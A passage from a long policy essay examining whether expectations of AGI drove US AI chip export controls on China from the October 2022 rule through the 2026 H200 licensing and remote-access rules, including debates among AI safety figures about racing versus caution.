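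Their plan requires each side to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. China might attack needlessly if it wrongly believed that an American lab was close, and an American lab might hide a real breakthrough. The Cairo Review's writer feared that such uncertainty would itself lead to preemptive strikes.

Mark Beall, who had worked on AI at the Pentagon, offered the most explicit attempt to combine racing with caution. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to AI safety researchers, described two races. One was the competition with China for economic and military supremacy. The other was toward AGI, which he called "humanity against time", and he thought that confusing the two would be catastrophic. His plan had three parts:

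- *Protect*: tighten export controls, stop Chinese researchers from renting restricted chips through the cloud, limit the release of powerful model weights, and fund research on making AI do what people intend at the level of the Manhattan Project.
- *Promote*: get AI into the armed forces much faster, build power plants and data centers, and sell American AI to allies.
- *Prepare*: test models in secret for loss-of-control risks, watch for foreign AGI programs, seek an AGI treaty with China, and plan for nationalizing the labs if all else fails.

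Beall thought the United States could not win an AGI race with China and could only survive it. He said that export controls had perhaps come too late. His two races are hard to separate in practice, because the data centers that serve the army and the economy also train the next frontier model, and the Chinese government can't easily tell which race an American data center is for. An official who has never thought about AGI could also support nearly everything under "promote" and much of "protect" in his plan while ignoring the treaty.

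### Doubts within the AI safety community

Other people who feared AI catastrophe doubted that competing with China would reduce the danger. A week after the October 2022 controls came out, Stephen Clare asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how they would affect existential risk (poppinfresh 2022, *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*). He thought the net effect was unclear. The controls might delay a dangerous moment when China overtook the United States, but they might also make war more likely, by making the two economies less dependent on each other, and make it harder to cooperate on pandemics and climate change.

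The commenters disagreed. One thought the controls would slow Chinese AI by a few years, but that the United States would lose its leverage because it could no longer threaten to withhold chips if China ignored safety standards. He wanted OpenAI and DeepMind to reach AGI first because he thought they at least took existential risk seriously. Another asked why he assumed that the Chinese government cared less about such risks, and pointed to AI principles from a Beijing research institute that encouraged research on the dangers of AGI. A third expected the controls to convince China that it was in an arms race and should invest more.

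Clare was surprised by how strong the controls were, and one commenter thought it very unlikely that concern about transformative AI had even partly motivated them. This suggests that the wider community had not planned the policy, although a few well-placed members could have worked on it without saying so on a public forum.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the entente strategy in "The Hopium Wars" (2024). He argued that people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Racing to build it first would therefore be suicidal, in his view, because no one, including the winner, would control the result. He proposed that the United States and China each ban uncontrollable AGI at home, out of self-interest, and compete instead over AI tools that people can control.

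Tegmark and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard AGI is to control. If a careful developer with a year to spare can probably control it, it matters a great deal who builds it first, but if nobody can, an American victory is no better than a Chinese one. They also disagree about China. Tegmark's proposal works only if the Chinese government would see the danger and restrain its own companies. Someone who shares his fears about control but thinks such restraint is unlikely may still prefer an American lead.

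Transformer's 2026 article is a criticism from inside this community, since Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder and pays for the writer's residency. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind it and calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Beall had nearly the opposite regret. He told his audience that many AI safety people had avoided Washington because they thought talking about AGI there might speed up its development. As a result, he said, many officials did not know that AGI could come soon.

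### Who started the race story

AI safety advocates did not create the general idea of an AI race with China. Transformer traces American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018, the year before CSET opened, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

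AI safety advocates contributed more to the idea of a race to AGI. According to an article in the Cairo Review, Nick Bostrom, who led the Oxford institute where Matheny had worked, was early to suggest that the first to build advanced AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom was not writing about competition between the United States and China. After ChatGPT came out, according to Transformer, some policymakers combined his idea with the belief that AGI was near and concluded that the United States had to stop China from getting it first. Sam Altman had made a cruder version of this argument as early as 2017, when he told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

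The view that advocates used an existing idea fits CSET's early work fairly well. Its researchers took Washington's interest in export controls as given and argued for controls they thought would work, in terms officials already used. Matheny also sat on the commission that Schmidt chaired. In 2021 the commission called for tighter equipment controls and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, but its report left out existential risk, as a commenter on Clare's post complained. If Matheny had hoped to make the commission more cautious, he had limited success. Whether he or his colleagues deliberately played up China to get attention for AI safety is a matter of speculation.

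Companies used the race with China to argue for rules that suited them. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI later mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited it as a reason to relax copyright rules. But companies were already using this argument before CSET existed, so they did not need to learn it from AI safety advocates. Aschenbrenner and Amodei themselves called for beating China, so nobody co-opted their argument.

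Others had already declared a race with China when AI safety advocates joined it. The advocates seem to have contributed mainly practical advice about chips and, later, an argument that coming second would be disastrous. The advice is better documented than its effect on the officials who wrote the chip controls.

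## The October 2022 chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department cut off sales to China of the best AI chips and many tools for making them. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, so the officials who wrote the rule were not reacting to the public excitement about AI that followed. But some of them had been thinking about advanced AI for years. They may have wanted to keep China from reaching AGI, or mainly to hold back its armed forces.

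### From Huawei to a whole country

The first Trump administration had tried something similar against a single company, the Chinese technology firm Huawei. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, the administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, so firms needed a license to sell it American technology. The listing hurt Huawei much less than officials had promised, because suppliers argued that goods they shipped from outside the United States were not American exports.

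In 2020 the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, an obscure provision that lets the United States regulate goods made abroad with American technology. This allowed it to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, from supplying Huawei. The administration also restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to limit the Dutch company ASML's sales of its most advanced machines.

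Chris McGuire, who led research for the national commission on AI that Eric Schmidt chaired, told The Wire China that the United States had a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that Trump's officials had shown the country had the legal tools to use it. By 2021 McGuire had joined the Biden administration, as had Buchanan, Khan and others from CSET.

They had instructions to work on controls on chipmaking tools as early as Biden's presidential transition. Sullivan backed them, and they extended the plan to AI chips. Several former officials described Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, as a key architect because he got several departments to cooperate. Biden told the team to keep the chip controls narrow and "surgical", but four people recalled his instruction to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China more broadly.

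Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but the United States wanted Japan and the Netherlands to join, and talks with them moved slowly. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, Nvidia's most powerful chip, which was about to go into full production. In August, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China held large military exercises around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises made the controls more urgent, though the controls were not a direct response to them. That month the government told Nvidia that it needed licenses to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China.

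### How the chip limit worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, published the rule as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau required a license for sales to China and told exporters to expect a refusal in most cases. A chip needed a license if it reached two limits.

One limit was on how much arithmetic the chip could do. A chip can calculate with long, precise numbers or with short, rough ones, and it gets through more of the short ones each second. To compare chips, the rule multiplied speed by the length of the numbers:

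**total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits**

The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's published specifications give the A100 a speed of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, so the result is the same. (The name "total processing performance" dates from 2023. The 2022 rule called the measure "bits x TOPS", and companies complained that it never defined an "operation".)

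The other limit was on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. It was set at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the A100's speed. The A100 only just reached both limits, so officials probably chose them with that chip in mind.

Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published soon after the announcement, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained that this limit was meant to spare powerful chips used in single machines, such as game consoles. He also called the policy a landmark in US-China relations.

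The link limit also gave Nvidia a way around the rule. It made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links than the A100 and H100. The A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia didn't need a license to sell it. Because it calculated as fast as the A100, Chinese developers could still train large models on it, though less efficiently.

### Chipmaking tools and goods made abroad

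When Nvidia disclosed the restrictions on its chips in September, critics objected that a chip ban would strengthen China's own chip industry. Flynn had raised a similar objection in 2020. Allen thought the critics were right about a ban on chips alone, but the October rule also restricted the tools for making chips.

The rule required licenses for American goods going to any factory in China that made advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the official announcement, listed the thresholds:

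- processors and other logic chips with three-dimensional transistors, made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or better
- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, with a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the circuits fit together) of 18 nanometers or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

The bureau would normally refuse licenses for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for foreign-owned ones. Americans also needed a license to help such factories, for example by servicing their machines. The rules also restricted parts that Chinese companies could use to build their own chipmaking machines.

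According to CSIS, the United States had traditionally tried to stay two generations of chip technology ahead of China. The new rule was intended to push China below the level it had already reached. SMIC had begun mass production of 14-nanometer chips only that year, eight years after Intel, and Allen thought the rule was an attempt to shut down that production line.

The foreign direct product rule extended the chip ban beyond American companies. For example, a factory in Taiwan making an AI chip designed by a Chinese firm needed an American license if the chip reached the limits, the factory used certain American technology, software or equipment to make it, and the factory knew it was going to China. Every advanced chip factory depended on American equipment, so Chinese firms could not avoid the rule by switching suppliers.

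In 2022, officials tried to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own companies instead of using the foreign direct product rule to ban foreign-made chipmaking tools. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that using the rule would have been the more aggressive choice. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed to figures showing that exports of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the controls began.

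In January 2023 Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in Washington, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to follow the United States. They disagreed with the United States about which companies and tools to restrict and whether their nationals could service machines in China, and American rules stayed stricter. Kazuto Suzuki, who teaches technology policy at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing AI for military use, but also that it could accept lost sales more easily than a conflict with the United States.

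### The rules of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 the government dropped the link-speed limit, as CSET explained in a guide to the new rule. A chip whose total processing performance was at least 4,800 now needed a license however slow its links were, which covered the A800:

| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 |
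| License needed for China, 2022 rule | Yes | No |
| License needed for China, 2023 rule | Yes | Yes |

The government also wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying many smaller chips that together equaled a restricted one, Export Compliance Daily reported. It added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a chip with total processing performance as low as 1,600 fell under the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92. The A100's area is 826 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 6.04. Cutting an A100 into three would give each piece a total processing performance of 1,664 and the same density, so each piece would still need a license.

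A lower tier covered weaker chips for data centers. The rule covered chips not designed or marketed for data centers only if their total processing performance reached 4,800, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law firm's summary. The rule also required licenses for sales to more countries and to the overseas branches of Chinese companies, which could otherwise have bought chips outside China.

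The December 2024 rule restricted high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to an AI processor and feeds it data quickly. Without it, even a fast processor is idle much of the time. The December rule also applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking tools made anywhere in the world, as Buchanan had wanted, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

### What the officials said they wanted

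In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to make faster military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and watch its own citizens. The bureau noted China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it did not mention AGI and presented AI as a means to these military and surveillance ends.

The officials who drafted the rule may have had other reasons too. The export control law refers to national security and foreign policy, and a rule is easier to defend in those terms by pointing to missiles than by predicting AGI. But the military reasons don't look like a pretext, since the department had already put several Chinese supercomputing centers on the Entity List over suspected nuclear weapons work.

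Sullivan gave a broader reason in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said it was no longer enough to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of China in technologies such as semiconductors, and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible." The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) described the speech as a preview of the controls.

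Someone who expected AGI soon would want the largest possible lead, but so might someone who only thought that better chips help with almost everything a modern military does. In 2025 Sullivan told The Wire China that frontier AI would give its owner strategic, military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender. That is closer to an AGI argument, but he made it three years after the rule.

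Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He also said that he and others arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power was central to AI. Their conviction came largely from a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on scaling laws, which are formulas for how much an AI model improves with more computing power. The release of GPT-3 that year was further evidence that spending more on computing produced more capable models.

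These statements are compatible. The scaling laws don't predict when AGI will arrive, but people who trust them and see developers using ever more computing power will probably expect much more powerful AI before long. Buchanan said that in 2021 he couldn't prove his hypotheses to anyone. He and his colleagues could have believed them privately while persuading other departments with arguments about nuclear weapons and codebreaking. If so, the team and the officials it persuaded may have supported the same rule for different reasons.

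Outside observers had to guess at the motives from the policy. Allen concluded in 2022 that the administration "believes the hype" about AI's power to transform national security. A later CSIS paper, *Securing the AGI Laurel*, went further and described the controls as half of a strategy to hold China back while propelling the United States toward AGI. That may be the purpose the controls came to serve, but the paper is weaker evidence of the motives in 2022 than the recollections of someone who worked on the controls.

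### Racing or caution?

The October 2022 rule was a racing policy. Its stated purpose was to limit China, and it slowed Chinese developers by making their chips scarcer or worse. It restricted American chip companies too. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, according to The Wire China, although the company's sales there almost tripled because demand grew quickly. American companies also couldn't put the best chips in their own data centers in China.

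The October 2022 rule did not restrict AI research in the United States. OpenAI could still train models of any size, with or without safety tests. The rule also did not require US developers to use any of the resulting lead over China for safety work, which would have needed a separate policy.

The rule probably didn't speed up American AI much directly. Some companies told the bureau that the rule might slow it down, because American firms reinvest their profits from China in research. The bureau replied that it had tried to keep the controls focused, but that such concerns could not stop it from protecting national security.

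### Did belief in AGI cause it?

The timing fits a belief in powerful AI better than a belief in AGI within a few years. The team was confident in computing power before the rule, but Buchanan's account doesn't show that he or his colleagues predicted a date for AGI at that time.

Older motives explain much of the rule. CSIS described how the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university in 2015, but the university got them through shell companies and used them in new supercomputers. China also has a policy, military-civil fusion, of making the best civilian technology available to its armed forces. Allen thought officials had concluded that the only realistic way to keep chips from the Chinese military was to stop selling them to anyone in China. Officials could have reached that conclusion without expecting AGI, or even much better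 AI.

It is less clear that military worries alone would have produced such a broad ban. A member of the public told the Bureau of Industry and Security that Chinese military systems mostly used older chips made in China. The bureau conceded that this was true of some weapons, but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons needed advanced chips. That is a good reason to restrict supercomputers, but a weaker one for keeping A100s from a Chinese internet company.

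Strict chip controls also arguably make the most sense if something decisive will happen soon. A ban encourages China to build its own industry, so the US lead it creates may not last. A few years' delay is worth far more if AGI arrives in those years. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) similarly argued, about later policy, that the objections to selling China more chips depended on superintelligence being close. But the 2022 rule also restricted chipmaking tools, which could delay China for much longer, and a temporary military lead has some value even without AGI.

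A dispute in 2023 suggests that officials' views about AI affected how strict the controls were. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, a person familiar with the debate told The Wire China. The White House and the other three agencies involved rejected the proposal. Raimondo, who supported much of the tightening, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". The government might have settled for a looser limit if there had been less pressure from people convinced that computing power was decisive.

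The rule's design shows that officials had AI in particular in mind. Programs that simulate nuclear explosions have traditionally used 64-bit numbers. The A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion operations per second on those numbers, according to Nvidia's figures, which gives it a score of 1,248, well under the limit. It exceeded the limit, with a score of 4,992, on the shorter numbers that developers use for AI. The rule dealt with supercomputers separately and measured them at 64 and 32 bits. Allen also reported that the administration meant to keep the chip limits fixed while chips elsewhere improved, so that China would fall further behind each year. Officials would want that if they expected AI to matter much more in the future than it did in 2022. But AI chips are also useful for surveillance and autonomous weapons, so officials could have chosen all of these features without expecting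 AGI.

Policy did become stricter as officials and the public took AI more seriously. The 2023 rule put more emphasis on trained AI models and warned that China could use them to improve its weapons. But the government also had to deal with the A800 and with congressional Republicans, who were accusing the bureau of putting companies' interests before national security. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have used the density limit in 2022 and restricted high-bandwidth memory sooner, so these changes partly corrected earlier technical choices.

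Pressure on China also did not rise steadily with interest in AI. In *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, published around the rule's first anniversary with a guest essay by Slesinger, Schneider wrote that the administration seemed to have backed away from the aggressive version of Sullivan's policy to stabilize relations with China. ChatGPT had been out for almost a year by then. Belief in the importance of computing power probably made the 2022 controls earlier and broader than they otherwise would have been, but the case that officials adopted them because they expected AGI soon is much weaker.

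## Chip export policy from the 2025 diffusion rule to the H200 sales

US chip export controls tightened at the start of 2025 but had loosened by the end of the year. In January, in its last full week, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to nearly the whole world. By December, Trump was offering China the H200, which has about three times the processing performance of the A100, a chip Biden had banned. If confidence in computing power made the 2022 controls stricter, the controls should have kept tightening as more officials came to expect AGI.

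### The diffusion rule

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created what the law firm Kelley Drye, in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), called a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips. How strictly it applied depended on the country:

- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could go on buying chips almost freely.
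- Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, faced a cap. Through 2027 each could import chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million, which is about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out.

Small orders did not count toward the cap, and companies that met security standards could apply to build larger data centers in the capped countries.

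The rule also put an export control on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, unless the developer had published the weights. A data center with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would reach that threshold in about a month.

The bureau justified these measures by arguing that more capable models could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and have military uses. It said only that performance "may continue" to improve as developers scaled up their models. Like Sullivan's view of AGI, this is a planning assumption without a date.

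The diffusion rule was mainly a racing policy. It would have limited data centers abroad while leaving American companies free to train any model at home. Its export control on model weights and its security standards served both racing and caution. The rule did not require anyone to use the resulting American lead for safety work.

Belief in near-term AGI probably influenced this rule more than it influenced the 2022 controls. Buchanan was still Biden's AI adviser, and his interview with Klein about short timelines came only two months later. The rule's design also suggests this influence. Fear of smuggling can explain requiring licenses for chips going to Malaysia, but it doesn't easily explain a ceiling on chips going to Switzerland. A ceiling makes more sense if officials thought the location of the world's computing power would soon matter a great deal. But a government might also set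 a ceiling to keep a growing industry at home, whatever it believed about AGI.

### o3, DeepSeek and the repeal

The rule came out between the announcements of two important AI models. OpenAI announced the first, o3, on 20 December 2024. It did far better than earlier models on hard mathematics and on puzzles testing abstract reasoning, partly because it computed for much longer before answering. People who expected AGI soon took o3 as evidence that they were right. Its longer computation also suggested that developers would need many chips to run models as well as to train them, which strengthened the case for limiting chips abroad. But it weakened the case for the weight control, because the number of operations used in training is a poorer measure of a model that improves by thinking longer.

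DeepSeek released R1 a week after the rule. The company had reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day when investors reacted. R1 made the rule's control on model weights look less useful, because DeepSeek had published the weights of a model comparable to those the rule protected. It also helped critics argue that countries under the cap would turn to Chinese technology.

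R1 was weaker evidence against the chip controls themselves. DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on H800s, so R1's success showed what good engineers could do with chips that the 2022 rule had allowed.

Some lawyers expected Trump to keep the diffusion rule. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a client alert from late January, predicted that the concerns behind it would "continue to motivate Trump Administration officials". But on 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the bureau announced it would rescind the rule. It also told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

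The bureau said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Trump was visiting the Persian Gulf that week, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted large numbers of American chips. None of these reasons depends on when AGI will arrive. But an official who expected it within two years would probably have kept the rule even though it offended Poland and Switzerland.

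### The H20: ban, license and revenue share

Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the 2023 rule. It calculated slowly, with a total processing performance of 2,368, about half the rule's main limit, but its memory was faster than the H100's. When a model generates an answer, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them, especially models like R1 that write out long chains of reasoning. R1 gave China hawks a new argument for banning it.

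In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and said he wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

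The administration went from banning the sales to licensing them in three months, and its officials gave no sign in that time that they had changed their minds about AGI. The trade talks better explain the reversal, though Sacks called AGI overhyped in the same month as the revenue deal, and his doubts may have made the sales easier to accept.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, for a 25% fee to the government, as JD Supra (2026) recounts. Officials had been able to defend the H20 as a weak chip, but the H200 was nearly seven times as fast at the calculations used in training:

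| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second, 16-bit numbers | 148 | about 990 |
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 |

Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, wrote to the administration that the Justice Department had recently described the H200 as "integral to modern military applications", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*.

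The bureau put Trump's decision into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then it had presumed that it would refuse licenses for such chips. Now it would decide case by case if a chip's total processing performance was below 21,000 and its memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's chip only just met the first limit, at about 20,900, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceeded it. A company applying for a license had to show several things:

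- The sale would not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for Americans.
- Shipments of that chip to China would not exceed half of what American customers had received.
- The buyer would screen its own customers and stop unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States would test a sample before export.

The easier treatment applied only to chips going from the United States to China or Macau. The bureau would still normally refuse to license the same chips for a Chinese company's data center in, say, Malaysia. Sending the chips through the United States may also have helped the government collect its money. Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) noted that the government at the same time raised tariffs on chips with the same performance limits.

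The bureau presented the change as a way to preserve American leadership in AI, and did not mention AGI in its explanation. It wanted to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities would not "exceed" those of the United States. In 2022, Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead, a more ambitious goal that fits an expectation of near-term AGI better.

Congress was less comfortable with the sales, and some members changed their minds. In December Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, defended the decision after a private conversation with Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department. Mast told Fox News that it was part of a strategy to increase America's market share and widen its lead (*Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm*). By January he was warning that if Nvidia could sell its chips freely, China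 "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). When Sacks opposed his bill to give Congress a say in such sales, Mast replied that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s but that he himself advised the opposite (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

In the same month that Trump announced the H200 sales, Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI. The government was thus relaxing chip controls while taking AGI more seriously.

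### How many chips the government approved

In November 2026 Mast used his powers as chairman to publish the government's licensing figures. As of 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies across 21 applications, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says the Chinese military backs. The nearly 900,000 chips approved are more than 17 times the roughly 50,000 that the diffusion rule would have allowed a country like Switzerland through 2027. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the change because the H200 was an older chip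 by 2026, but the change was still very large.

However, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) listed several approved orders as still "not shipped". Nvidia said it had received some licenses but had "since stopped shipping H200s to China". China may not have wanted many of the chips. In January, on the day the bureau posted its new rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

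The licenses may therefore have helped Chinese AI much less than the total suggests. They are still good evidence of what American officials thought, because the officials approved the sales without knowing that many of the chips would stay in the United States.

### The case for selling and the hawks' answer

Trump said the sales would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, they will find it harder to switch to Chinese chips, and the United States will keep some leverage over them.

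Nvidia's Huang argued that a sales ban gives Huawei a protected home market, where it can sell enough chips to improve them and eventually set standards for the rest of the world, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Supporters of sales add that the revenue pays for research that keeps American companies ahead.

This is close to Khan and Flynn's 2020 advice to restrict chipmaking equipment but keep selling China finished chips. But they would have refused sales to the Chinese military, while the Trump administration approved chips for companies that the Pentagon had linked to the Chinese military.

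Selling H200s to China might slow Huawei a little, but it probably couldn't keep China dependent on American chips if the Chinese government was determined to replace them. The government wanted to replace them whether or not China could buy them, and it had already discouraged purchases of the H20. Chinese companies could train models on H200s while Huawei improved its own chips, and then switch.

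The hawks answered that the controls were working. In April 2026, after a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said the controls had strengthened America's advantage in an "AI Arms Race" and China was trying to catch up through smuggling, remote access and distillation. Supporters of sales replied that smuggling shows the controls can be evaded. Evasion is a reason to expect less from a ban, but a partly evaded ban can still make chips scarcer and more expensive.

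Mast mostly gave military reasons, such as the use of AI in Ukraine and Iran. But he also said AI would affect decisions about nuclear weapons, including "whose AI can improve faster, and whose can’t" (House Foreign Affairs Committee). This resembles the argument that the first country whose AI speeds up its own development will pull ahead, though Mast didn't say he expected AGI.

As with the 2022 controls, the strength of each side's case depends partly on how soon AGI arrives. Making China depend on American technology would benefit the United States over many years, if at all, whereas hundreds of thousands of H200s could help Chinese developers within months.

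### Remote access and the Nvidia scandal

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting time in data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that merely renting out computing power did not count as an export. On 15 November 2026 it changed that position with a rule on remote access to what it called "super intelligence" chips (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). "Super intelligence" is the White House's name for AI, so the term isn't evidence that officials expected superintelligence.

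Under the new rule, companies need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the center will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million in total processing performance. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported. The limit applies to linked data centers as well as single ones, so a company can't avoid it by splitting its work among several buildings. Recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see online, are exempt.

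The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data center later starts providing such access, its operator needs permission, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The bureau added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for American companies. It also formally repealed the diffusion rule, which no one had enforced. The promised replacement was therefore much narrower, targeting Chinese customers and likely smuggling routes without trying to limit how much computing power most countries could have.

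The courts may not accept all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority. The firm also saw signs of a split within the government, because the bureau had taken the unusual step of announcing that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

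The rule came days after Huang resigned from Nvidia. He had not disclosed a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China. American officials reportedly suspect the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, but Huang has said he doesn't believe she was a spy. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang was chief executive again by 3 December, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He said Nvidia had followed the law and had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

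Senators who agreed about chips at the hearing had different views on AI. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said there would be a winner in "the race to control machine intelligence". Warren said the country needed to rein in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence", but that nobody wanted the Chinese military to use American AI, whatever they thought of regulation (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). So we can't infer from someone's support for chip controls whether they want to speed up American AI or slow it down.

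Lawyers had expected a remote-access rule for some time, so the scandal can't fully explain it, though it probably helped the rule's supporters overcome its opponents. The new limits, and the pressure on Congress to add more, followed revelations about smuggling and espionage, which were reasons to tighten controls however far off AGI was.

### Why the government loosened the controls

Doubt about near-term AGI made the sales easier to justify, at least for Sacks. But doubt removes an objection to selling chips without providing a reason to sell them. The limits on H200 sales also suggest that officials still cared about keeping China behind. If they had thought AI was mostly hype, they would have had little reason to withhold Blackwell.

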